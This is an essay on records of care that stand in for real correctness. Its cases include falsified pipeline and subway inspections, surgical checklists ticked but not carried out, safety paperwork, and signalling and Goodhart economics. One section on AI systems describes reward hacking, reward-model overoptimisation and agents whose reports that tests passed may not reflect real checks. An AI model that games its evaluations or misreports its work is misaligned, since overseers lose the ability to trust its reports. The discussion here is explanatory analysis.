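# Displays of diligence that replace correctness, in hospitals, safety management, security and AI agents

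## What a visible check can and cannot prove

A display of diligence is a visible sign that someone did a piece of work with care, such as a ticked checklist, a signed risk assessment, a bag search at an airport, or a line in an AI system's report stating that the new code passed its tests. People rely on such signs when they cannot examine the work itself. This usually works well enough because careful people tend to leave such signs, but the signs can exist without good work, and vice versa.

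When a fire inspector tests a school's alarms and writes the results on a signed form, the testing is the check and the form is a record of it. Neither guarantees that the alarms will sound in a fire. In Durham County, North Carolina, an inspector allegedly copied the 2020 results onto the 2021 forms without doing the required tests, and the county fire marshal's office had to reinspect several schools (Insurance Journal, 2022). If so, the forms were complete but recorded no actual check, and readers could not tell from them what state the equipment was in, though it may well have been fine.

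An internal investigation at the Maryland utility Baltimore Gas and Electric confirmed that an inspector had falsified gas pipeline inspection reports over several years, according to CBS News' *Maryland Public Service commission claims BGE inspector falsified records*. The state regulator's engineers alleged that the company never carried out new inspections of the affected pipe. The company denied that the inspector's conduct had compromised safety. It could be right, because the false reports are almost no evidence of the pipe's condition, good or bad.

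A process artifact is a visible product of a procedure, such as a ticked form, a signed plan or a log entry. A rigor signal is a broader category that includes any feature of the work, or of a report on it, that makes an observer think someone took care, whether or not anyone did. Substantive correctness means that the work achieves its purpose, judged independently of how it was done or described. The assessor is whoever judges the work, such as an auditor, a customer, a paid rater or a computer program.

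### Why assessors read the record

Assessors use records mainly because correctness is hard to observe. A gas company has to dig up the street to inspect a weld directly. Federal prosecutors allege that two inspectors exploited this in and around New York City by fabricating hundreds of reports between 2016 and 2023, which led the utility to believe that critical welds had been tested when they had not (P&GJ, *Two Inspectors Charged with Faking Gas Pipeline Safety Tests in New York*).

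In other cases, people find out whether the work was correct too late for it to be of use, or never. A school with dead fire alarms looks the same as one with working alarms in any year without a fire. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, pointed out that employers face a mild version of this problem when they hire. They cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they judge by observable traits that have been associated with productivity in the past. People also give credit for visible effort for psychological reasons, but the difficulty of checking correctness directly is enough to explain most of the reliance on paperwork.

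Whole institutions can end up in this position. Strathern (1997) observed in *'Improving ratings'* that auditors in British universities in the 1990s examined the universities' arrangements for providing education more than the education students received. The accounting scholar Michael Power found something similar across the public sector. According to the London School of Economics' summary of his research, *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, organisations reshaped themselves to be auditable, and easily audited risks drew more attention than difficult and complex ones.

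### How much a sign is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a sign exactly. Write the assessor's belief as odds, the chance that the work is correct divided by the chance that it is not. Then

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often the sign appears on correct work than on incorrect work. At a ratio of 1 the sign carries no information.

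Suppose 70% of the work in some field is correct, so the starting odds are 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.3. Suppose also that work is signed after a real check, which passes 98% of correct work and 20% of incorrect work. (The 20% miss rate is reasonable, since human inspectors typically make errors at rates of 20 to 30% on complex visual tasks.) The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9, which raises the odds to about 11.4 and the probability that signed work is correct to about 92%. If 95% of incorrect work is signed instead, the ratio drops to 0.98 / 0.95, or 1.03, and the probability is about 71%, so the signature tells the assessor almost nothing beyond the 70% starting estimate.

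The decline between those two cases is gradual. The figures below are for inspectors who sign some share of the sheets without testing anything and always mark those sheets "pass".

| What lies behind the signature | Correct work signed | Incorrect work signed | Likelihood ratio | Chance that signed work is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real check every time | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 92% |
| No check on a quarter of sheets | 98.5% | 40% | 2.5 | 85% |
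| No check on half of sheets | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 79% |
| A signature on nearly everything | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 71% |

Nearly all of the damage is in the column for incorrect work. Correct work is signed at about the same rate in every row, so an assessor who follows up only on good outcomes will notice nothing wrong. The sheet also looks the same in every row, so someone has to examine a sample of the work itself to find out which row applies.

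A missing signature can still be of some use as a warning after signatures have stopped providing any reassurance. Where the check is real, unsigned work has less than a 6% chance of being correct, compared with 70% for all work before the check. Where nearly everything gets signed, unsigned work has a 48% chance of being correct, which is still well below 70%, but only 3% of the work goes unsigned.

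### Three ways a sign loses its value

The simplest failure is a record of a check that nobody carried out. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Former and Current MBTA Employees Charged for Conspiracies to Falsify Red Line* (2026) describes an indictment of track inspectors on Boston's subway, who recorded their inspections in a phone application that generated reports. Prosecutors allege that during much of 2024 inspectors filed reports on inspections they had not done. Some allegedly lengthened the recorded duration to avoid scrutiny and entered train numbers they had found online instead of riding the trains. A suspicious reader would look for a plausible duration and a specific train number. Hospitals have a much less dramatic version of this problem, in which staff record a surgical checklist as complete more often than observers see them go through it.

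An inspector may also really carry out a check that cannot find or prevent the fault. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the battery and horn work, but the alarm can pass and still stay silent in a fire if dust has blocked the path to the sensor. In other cases, the inspector records the fault correctly but nobody repairs it. The assessor's arithmetic is the same as for a forged form, since a test that misses 95% of faults also leads to a signature on 95% of incorrect work. But the remedy is different, because closer supervision of inspectors will stop forgery but won't help with a blocked smoke alarm.

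A measure can also lose its value as evidence because someone chose it for how it would look to an audience. In security, measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer are usually called security theater. A measure chosen for its appearance may still reduce the actual hazard, but only by luck. Its presence is poor evidence that it works, because the people who chose it would have done so whether or not it worked.

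People can do all of this without intending to deceive anyone. A nurse who ticks a box from habit at the end of a long shift may sincerely believe that the step took place. The person pressing the test button is following the instructions exactly, and an official who orders a visible measure may think that calming the public is worth the money. Similarly, Spence wrote that a job applicant who acquires an education "need not think of himself as signaling", though the employer still learns from it. Catching liars will therefore fix only part of the problem.

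### Why rewarding a sign erodes it

Signs of diligence become less reliable when people can gain from displaying them. Three ideas from economics explain why, and each points to a different weakness.

In Spence's model of costly signalling, a sign distinguishes people only if it costs some of them more than others to produce. His example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2, and education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to everyone at or above some level y* and 1 to everyone below it. The less productive workers stay out if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers get the education if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. If education cost both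 groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. An inspector's signature doesn't meet Spence's condition, because signing takes a careless inspector no more effort than a careful one, and if anything less, since the careful inspector also has to do the test.

The spread of large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, provided something close to a natural experiment on Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs where applicants send a written proposal with their bid. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs fitted the job posting. Before the models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower bid did, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value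 tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once the models were widely used, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. In the paper's simulation of a market with no such signal, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

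Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some members a one-click tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell them apart from those written with it. Employers shifted their attention to work histories, and the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, though they regard this result as preliminary. It is slightly at odds with the simulation, where a worker's visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability and so are a poor substitute for the letters. The harm done when a signal stops being informative seems to depend on what other information the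 assessor can use.

Goodhart's law is the broader and vaguer idea. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in an open-science glossary, gives the best-known version, Strathern's, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name covers several mechanisms. The measure may be an imperfect proxy, so that choosing the highest scores partly selects for luck. It may track the goal over the normal range but not at extremes. People may manipulate it. Or the measure and the goal may share a cause. Thorough inspectors find more faults and also write longer reports, so a manager who demands longer reports will get them without making the inspectors more thorough.

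Goodhart's law has exceptions, and its popular wording is too strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a measure as the goal plus an error and ask what happens to the goal as selection on the measure gets harsher. When both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising. If the two are independent and the goal has twice the variance, about two-thirds of each extra point on the measure reflects the goal. But the correlation between measure and goal disappears among the top scorers, so the measure can no longer rank them against each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. They also construct a bad case, where extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for the highest scores then drives the goal towards its minimum.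 Finding out which case a given checklist score resembles takes data.

The multitask agency model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) describes a worker who divides limited attention among several duties. Paying more for one duty draws attention away from the others. Piece rates increase output at the expense of quality if volume is easier to count, and teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and writing. (A footnote gives a cruder example, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed test answers to students to improve her own performance rating.) The case for rewarding any one activity therefore weakens as the competing activities get harder to measure, and a flat wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. An inspector has to both test equipment and complete forms, but head office can see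 only the forms, so rewarding completed forms may draw attention away from testing.

### The same problem in AI systems

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write documents or code. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to read files and run commands. Its transcript is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model is trained to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure.

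An agent's closing statement that all tests passed is a process artifact, like the inspector's signature. Unlike a fire marshal, the assessor has a transcript to check. The transcript normally shows whether the agent ran any tests and what the results were, but it does not establish whether they were the right tests.

The economics carries over to AI with little change. A score can reward an irrelevant feature by accident. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical predictor that learns to credit length because informative answers tend to be long, so training produces longer answers that are no better. Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model directly in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. The system divides a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number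 λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives behaviour. The system then weights a dimension outside the evaluation at only 1 − λ times its true importance.

Suppose two dimensions are equally important, the evaluation covers only one of them and weights it correctly, and λ is one half. The visible dimension then keeps its full weight and the hidden one gets half. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the visible dimension and 20% into the hidden one, whereas the designer would have wanted an even split.

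Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of optimization and not a correctable bug. Their proof supports the direction of the effect better than it supports that description. The size of the distortion depends on λ, which someone has to estimate by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation, and a small λ would mean a small problem. Their argument about agents is more worrying. An agent has to get each tool right, and also each pair of tools that interact, so ten tools can involve as many as 45 interactions in addition to the ten individual uses. Unless evaluation effort grows about as fast as the number of pairs, evaluation covers a smaller share of quality as agents gain tools.

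### What records are good for

Paperwork still has value, because real checks catch lapses. In the worked example, 30 of every 100 pieces of work are faulty, and the check stops 24 of them while mistakenly holding back one or two sound ones. Whoever uses the work benefits, even if no assessor ever reads the form. Following a procedure also helps competent people remember a step they would have skipped on a bad day.

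Records also make later investigation possible. The Maryland engineers asked for a complete list of every project that the discredited inspector had "inspected", which was feasible only because his name is on the reports. In Boston, prosecutors compared the times on the inspection reports with the times when the inspectors were allegedly in a yard with a break room. Even a false report gives investigators a time, a place and a result to check against other evidence, which they would not have if the inspector had filed nothing.

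Sometimes the record is the only evidence available. Nobody will dig up every weld under New York or light a fire in a school to test its alarms. An assessor still has to decide whether to turn on the gas, and a test report is far better than no report if someone occasionally repeats the inspector's work.

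## Surgical checklists recorded as complete but not carried out

Surgery is an unusually good setting for comparing records of care with the care itself. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, and most operating rooms now have to use it. The team goes through the list aloud at three fixed points in an operation, and someone records that they did. An observer in the room can therefore check whether the record is true.

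The original list has 19 items in three stages. Sign in takes place before the anaesthetic, while there is still time to prepare or to stop. Staff confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and the part of the body, and check for allergies, a difficult airway and a risk of heavy bleeding. Time out takes place just before the first incision. The team members introduce themselves and confirm the patient, procedure and site again, which is the last chance to avoid operating on the wrong side. The surgeon and anaesthetist also describe what could go wrong. Sign out takes place before the patient leaves the room. AHRQ's *Appendix I. Checklist Observation Tool and FAQs*, an observation form from a US government health agency, lists the sign out topics as the instrument, sponge and needle counts, the name of the procedure, specimen labels, equipment problems and concerns about recovery. These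 checks should catch a sponge left inside the patient or a biopsy labelled with the wrong name.

Documented compliance is the share of cases in which a record shows that staff followed a procedure, while observed compliance is the share in which an observer saw them follow it. Official figures tend to be documented compliance. *Quality statement 6* from NICE, which sets standards for British health care, divides the number of operations with a completed checklist by the number of operations, and suggests taking the data from local sources such as electronic patient records. Every Ontario hospital that performs surgery must report its checklist use to the government and the public, according to The Ottawa Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist* page.

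CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL) Archives* (2023) lists one hospital's recorded completion rates for each half-year from 2013 to 2019, all at least 97%. In 2016 staff recorded the checklist as complete in all 7,548 operations.

### A hospital with a perfect record

In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (2021), Brown, Bermingham and colleagues measured documented and observed compliance with the checklist at their own hospital. An audit of patient notes found 100% compliance, but auditors who watched operations in person found 3.5%.

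A box that staff tick in every case has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the tick is no evidence that the check was done. At this hospital, someone who found a completed checklist in a patient's notes and concluded that the team had followed it would have had only about a 3.5% chance of being right. Unlike a noisy record, a completion rate of 100% also gave managers nothing to investigate. Brown and colleagues warn that hospitals relying on paper audits can be unaware of serious safety problems.

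The hospital then replaced the paper checklist with a reusable laminated form, ran an education and marketing campaign for all the professions involved, coached particular staff, and kept adjusting the process in response to their comments. Auditors observed operations in five rounds over four cycles of changes, and compliance rose to 63%. In surveys, staff reported that the new process made patients safer and fitted easily into their work.

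Staff reused the new form for the next patient, so it couldn't be kept in the last patient's notes, and it was more useful to the people in the room than to an auditor. It is hard to know how much this mattered, since the hospital made all its changes together and had no comparison group. People also tend to behave better when someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect), so some of the rise to 63% may have disappeared once the auditors left. The initial 3.5% is more striking because an observer was watching those teams too.

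### Video against the electronic record

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared electronic checklist records with video and sound recordings of the same 45 gynaecological operations. A system called the OR Black Box made the recordings in one operating room in Copenhagen between August and October 2021. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, and the researchers counted an item as complete if somebody said it aloud at the right stage of the operation. By this standard the teams completed 47% of the items, while the electronic record showed 89%. The record also showed a sign out in 42 operations, but the video showed one in only 36.

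The way the hospital organised the task probably contributed. The list appeared only on a computer screen, and one nurse had to tick every item, including those that belonged to the surgeon or anaesthetist. In the sign-in records for 31 operations, the nurse had ticked nearly everything, always including five items that were blank in all of the other 14. Those five included the risk of heavy blood loss and the check of the anaesthesia machine. This looks more like a difference in how people filled in the form than a difference between operations.

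The published counts are enough to calculate how often nurses ticked items the team had discussed and how often they ticked items the team had not discussed.

| Sign-in item | Discussed on video | Ticked in record | Ticked when discussed | Ticked when not discussed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the operation | 21 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 21 of 21 | 24 of 24 | 1.00 |
| Risk of inhaling stomach contents | 30 of 45 | 31 of 45 | 21 of 30 | 10 of 15 | 1.05 |
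| Risk of airway problems | 15 of 45 | 32 of 45 | 11 of 15 | 21 of 30 | 1.05 |
| Patient's consent | 32 of 45 | 42 of 45 | 31 of 32 | 11 of 13 | 1.14 |
| Known allergies | 37 of 45 | 40 of 45 | 34 of 37 | 6 of 8 | 1.23 |

The second row is the most worrying. The nurse ticked the item about as often when nobody had mentioned it as when somebody had. The totals are almost identical, at 30 and 31, so an auditor who compared only those would conclude that the record was accurate. The ratios are rough because they come from so few operations, but the record seems to have carried very little information about any individual patient, even where it was right on average.

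The video score is also biased and makes care look worse than it was. Staff checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but they rarely said so aloud, so the researchers scored these items as incomplete. Teams counted the sponges and instruments in every operation, but usually more than ten minutes before the final closure of the wound, so the count fell within sign out in only 42% of the sign outs held. A tick beside "count complete" was therefore true but often misleading about when the count took place. Møller and colleagues note that this matters because an early count may no longer be correct when the surgeon closes the wound.

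Much of the checklist's purpose is to make sure that everyone in the room knows the same things, and a silent check doesn't do that. In the Copenhagen operations, team members introduced themselves at time out in 3 of 45 cases, although the record showed introductions in 43.

### How far the 3.5% generalises

The compliance figure for the Copenhagen operations depends on how compliance is defined. All 45 teams held a time out, which gives 100%. The average team completed 47% of the items. No team completed more than 72%, so a standard that required every item would give 0%. A hospital with an observed compliance of 3.5% might therefore have teams that ignore the list, or teams that usually cover half of it and fail a strict test, which are very different situations for a patient.

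In *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, Wangoo, Ray and Ho (2016) reviewed 13 studies of compliance. Teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases in most of the studies, but completion ranged from under 30% to 85%. In the study that reported 85%, observers judged only 54% of that completion accurate. Sign out was consistently the weakest phase. At a Geneva hospital, Cullati and colleagues (2013) applied an especially strict rule, counting an item only if one person confirmed it and another validated it. Teams used the checklist in 99% of the 80 operations studied, but Wangoo and colleagues put actual compliance at 72%.

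Studies using other methods of observation mostly find a smaller gap than Brown and colleagues did. Salgado, Barber and Danic's *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording* (2019) used sound recordings from operating rooms and found that teams precisely carried out the checklist 73.6% of the time, compared with a previously reported rate of 97.6%. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) covers 294 observed operations in British hospitals, where audits also showed high compliance. Teams attempted a time out in 87% of the operations but, according to Wangoo and colleagues, communicated all the required information in 55%, and sign out took place in 9%.

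*Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) has the largest sample, analysing recordings of 7,243 operations at seven North American academic centres. Teams held a time out in 98.4% of operations and a debriefing in 62.3%. About three-quarters of the staff present paused for the time out. Teams covered 31.3% of the prompts when they introduced themselves and 18.7% when they did not. A record that the time out took place would have been accurate for nearly every operation, but it would not have shown that most of the discussion was missing.

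Compliance can also vary widely between hospitals that use the same checklist. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy*, watched 100 operations at each of two neighbouring hospitals in New Zealand. One had taken part in the WHO's original trial of the checklist, while the other had adopted it independently and merged it with existing practice.

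| Phase carried out | Original trial hospital | Neighbouring hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 96% | 31% |
| Time out | 99% | 48% |
| Sign out | 22% | 9% |

Engagement was better at the neighbouring hospital, where two or more of the professional groups took part more often. Its anaesthetic, surgical and nursing staff shared the job of leading the checklist, whereas nurses always led it at the trial hospital. A team can therefore complete more of the phases with fewer people engaged, and a single compliance figure won't show this.

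Recent work has tried to reduce the observer effect with permanent recording. The Copenhagen system had been running for nearly a year before the study, so staff had probably become used to it, although they and the patients had to consent to each recording. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) used the same technology for 212 procedures on blood vessels in Belgium and again found a gap between reported and observed use. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on that study, points out that the person who reports compliance in an ordinary audit belongs to the team that carried out the checklist, and may be under pressure to report a good figure. It also notes that the more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the list. Hospitals have no equivalent of an AI agent's transcript,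 so they need cameras or observers to find this out.

Recorded compliance is sometimes well below 100%, and such a record can be more useful than a near-perfect one. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026) reviewed all 101 operations from a two-week period at Prince Osman Digna Hospital in Sudan and found team introductions documented in only 22. Managers could see from this that something was wrong without posting anyone in the operating room. The hospital responded with staff education, standardised documentation and regular feedback, then audited another 203 operations. Standardised documentation makes the two audits harder to compare, because it can raise recorded compliance even if teams behave as before.

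I'd put little weight on 3.5% as an estimate for hospitals in general.

### Whether the checklist saves lives

False records do much more harm if the checklist works when teams use it properly. The best-known evidence that it does is *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), which compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%. A review by Haugen, Sevdalis and Søfteland (2019) cites these figures and treats the quality of implementation as a decisive factor.

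*Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted the checklist (about 109,000 operations) and the three months after (about 106,000). The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist in 98% of operations.

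Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario results, doubted that the hospitals were really using the checklist as widely as the 98% figure suggested. The Hospitalist reported his doubts in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), which Urbach himself co-wrote, offers evidence for this view. The 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists interviewed for it described a checklist that teams reviewed inconsistently and often documented as complete when it was not.

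Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick later debated the question with Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, whose team had developed the checklist, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Urbach and Dimick think it implausible that the checklist halved deaths. Modern hospitals already required most of its steps, and nobody has shown that any one of them alone reduces deaths. Surgical deaths were already falling, so any before-and-after comparison overstates the checklist's effect. The only published randomised trial at the time covered two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths. Staff in the trial knew which patients were getting the checklist, and the analysis left out patients in the checklist group whose teams had not complied.

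Haynes and Gawande reply that Ontario imposed the checklist quickly and that Urbach's team measured the results too soon. They point to Scotland, where a programme to help hospitals use the checklist coincided with a 39% fall in surgical deaths, while deaths among patients who had no operation did not fall similarly. They also object that the Ontario data included many minor outpatient procedures, but these patients rarely die, so including them lowers the death rate before and after the checklist was introduced and barely affects the percentage change.

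A rough calculation shows how much false adoption would reconcile the two results. Haynes and Gawande put the fall in deaths in the original trial at 46%. Suppose that a properly used checklist has this effect, that an improperly used one has none, and that nobody in Ontario was using one before. The 8.5% fall in Ontario would then mean that about 18% of operations had gained a properly used checklist. The confidence interval allows for a fall of up to 20%, which corresponds to about 43% of operations. If proper use was higher than that, the Ontario result is inconsistent with an effect as large as 46%. Rates of proper use observed elsewhere fall on both sides of 43%, so this explanation is possible but far from established. It also requires the background decline in surgical deaths to have been small, since any such decline would account for part of the 8.5%.

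Selection makes it hard to interpret studies that relate checklist completion to outcomes. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and Dimick discuss, deaths did not fall significantly after the checklist was introduced, yet patients with fully completed checklists had less than half the odds of dying. Teams that finish a checklist may be better teams, or may have more time because the patient is less ill. Also, a patient who dies on the operating table never reaches sign out, the last stage of the checklist. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but there was no effect across the state as a whole. Haynes and Gawande see this as evidence for proper implementation, while Urbach and Dimick think it shows that the better hospitals finished the programme. Haynes and Gawande largely accept the point about selection but argue that motivated teams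 still need a tool.

More recent studies measure checklist use by observing it. *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024) used AI to score video of checklist performance for 4,581 patients at one Texas hospital. Better performance was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.96) and slightly shorter stays. In a smaller study of 591 operations, reported by the trade magazine OR Manager, the result depended on the measure. Adherence to the checklist was about the same in operations with delays (96.3%) as in those without (95.6%), but fidelity, meaning purposeful completion of the items, was lower in the delayed operations (77.1% compared with 80.5%). Neither study rules out that good teams use checklists well and have fewer problems for other reasons.

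The Ontario study is good evidence that mandating the checklist produced little measurable benefit in the first three months, despite high reported compliance. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of actually using the list. But people who defend the checklist by arguing that teams didn't really use it need to measure use independently of the results. Otherwise, they could blame every disappointing outcome on poor implementation. My best guess is that proper use prevents some complications and perhaps some deaths, though probably not nearly half of them. A trial that randomly assigned hospitals to receive coaching and used video to measure what their teams did would test this much better than another comparison of ticked forms.

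## Safety paperwork that does not reduce hazards

Unlike the nurses in Copenhagen, who ticked items that their teams had not discussed, people in industrial safety often carry out the whole procedure without reducing the hazard. In a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) mention a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. A worker who followed every page would probably be no safer than someone who had read the label on the bottle.

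*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes two things that people tend to confuse. Safety work is activity whose main purpose is managing safety, such as risk assessments, inductions and audits. The safety of work is the actual prevention of injury, which depends on the surroundings, the people nearby, the tools and how the task is done.

Safety work can reduce danger, but usually only through several steps. A safety induction, for example, has to change what workers know, that knowledge has to change what they do on site, and the new behaviour has to reduce some danger. If each step succeeds half the time, one induction in eight reduces danger.

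Rae and Provan argue that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior". Injuries that did not happen are hard to measure, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead of evidence of safety. The performance may still be necessary, because a company that stopped could not convince its clients and regulators that it was doing enough, and they might not let it keep operating.

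### Four kinds of safety work

Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds, which *Smoke Screen Safety*, a hostile blog post about their paper, lists with short definitions.

| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirming that people value safety | A "safety moment", a few words about safety at the start of a meeting |
| Demonstrated | Proving safety to outsiders | A method statement that a contractor writes because an inspector will ask for it |
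| Administrative | Setting and following clear rules | Compiling injury statistics for the company's safety management system |
| Physical | Changing the work environment | Fitting a guardrail at the edge of a roof |

Only the physical kind of safety activity acts on the hazard directly. A single activity can be of more than one kind. For example, many Australian workers do a "Take 5", a brief check of the hazards around them, before starting a job. The check itself may help them, but they write it down so that they can show later that they did it.

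The blog post objects that safety is really about helping people tackle risk, not about any of these four things. This seems a fair criticism of the list, since a good conversation between a supervisor and a nervous apprentice does not fit easily under any of the headings. It does little to weaken the basic distinction, because one can still ask whether the conversation prevented an injury.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrate on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and that their organisations make physical safety work difficult for them. Many could not state an objective for their tasks. This is consistent with the tasks being a performance, but people also follow many useful routines they cannot explain.

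Regulators look at safety work because they, like other assessors, can rarely observe how safe the work itself is, and conditions on a site can be right one day and wrong the next. Rae describes roadside crews who maintain water pipes and move around so much that their own company has to phone the supervisor to find them. By the time a visitor arrives, the crew knows that someone is coming, but assessors can at least read the method statement in the office.

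### How safety clutter builds up

Safety clutter is the build-up of procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. Rae and colleagues defined the term this way in a 2018 paper. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2018 paper describes three ways clutter arises.

Duplication means that several activities do the same job. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 18 people from the Australian construction industry, includes an example from an employers' representative. Method statements had grown to between 60 and 90 pages and nobody read them, so companies added a Take 5 card that covered the same hazards. The card may well be the more useful of the two, but the companies kept the method statements, so workers now had both.

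Generalisation means applying a rule outside the setting where it makes sense, such as making office staff follow the same protocols as people doing dangerous fieldwork. Over-specification means adding detail until a simple precaution becomes a bureaucratic burden, and the weed-spraying document is an extreme case. A union representative told Lim and colleagues that method statements can be 32 pages long, and that after the first four or five pages he struggled to remember what he had read.

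Rules also accumulate because adding one is easier than removing one. Accidents and outside pressure often prompt new requirements, but organisations rarely have an occasion to review old ones. A form that takes each of 200 workers five minutes a day uses almost 17 hours of work daily, or about two full-time jobs, but no single worker loses enough time to complain. A manager who abolishes the form may get all the blame for the next accident and will get little credit for the time saved.

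The manager will also struggle to show that the form was useless. Suppose a site averages one serious accident every five years while using the form. If the form does nothing, the chance of a year without a serious accident after removing it is about 82%. If the form halved the risk, the chance is still about 67%. A year without a serious accident is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the form was useless as if it halved the risk, which is too little evidence to reassure a cautious board.

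### How paperwork leaves an organisation worse informed

Unnecessary safety paperwork wastes time and can also make people more confident than they should be. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance when nothing justifies it. They find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. An activity is blind if its result is about as likely when the system is unsafe as when it is safe (a likelihood ratio close to 1). This can happen in a hazard review when every participant already assumes that the equipment is safe.

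A review that passes almost every machine can leave managers overconfident. Suppose they correctly believe that a machine has a 90% chance of being safe, and they commission a review that passes 99% of safe machines and 95% of unsafe ones. A pass is then only about 1.04 times as likely for a safe machine as for an unsafe one, so by Bayes' rule it should raise their confidence from 90% to 90.4%. If they mistake the review for a real check, one for which this ratio is 4.9, their confidence rises to 97.8%. They now put the chance of danger at about 2%, when it is still nearly 10%. They would have been better informed without the review, and they may also cancel other checks that seem unnecessary.

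Some safety systems fail to collect information that workers already have. Workers at one company told Provan that they reported only "things that we can't hide", such as broken equipment that the engineers would notice anyway. Provan argues that people do the minimum when they expect others to judge and punish them for departing from the rules. The company may therefore record the fewest incidents where its workers are most afraid to report them.

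Written rules can also hide how people really work. If a safety precaution makes a task take two and a half times as long, and managers still allow only the original time, the crew will be tempted to skip the precaution except when someone is watching. Managers who see only the completed paperwork will conclude that their schedule is realistic.

Audits could correct these mistakes if the auditors examined the work. They often examine the management system. A contractor told Lim and colleagues that four or five external auditors reviewed its system within 12 months, each with different views on what it should contain, so staff kept revising it to satisfy them. Lim and colleagues also point to research by Hutchinson and others from 2024 on how far "audit masquerade" gives organisations a false sense of security. An auditor who checks only that a risk assessment exists, has a signature and follows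 the right format will pass a bad assessment as readily as a good one. (Who hires and pays the auditor matters as well.)

### The Nimrod safety case

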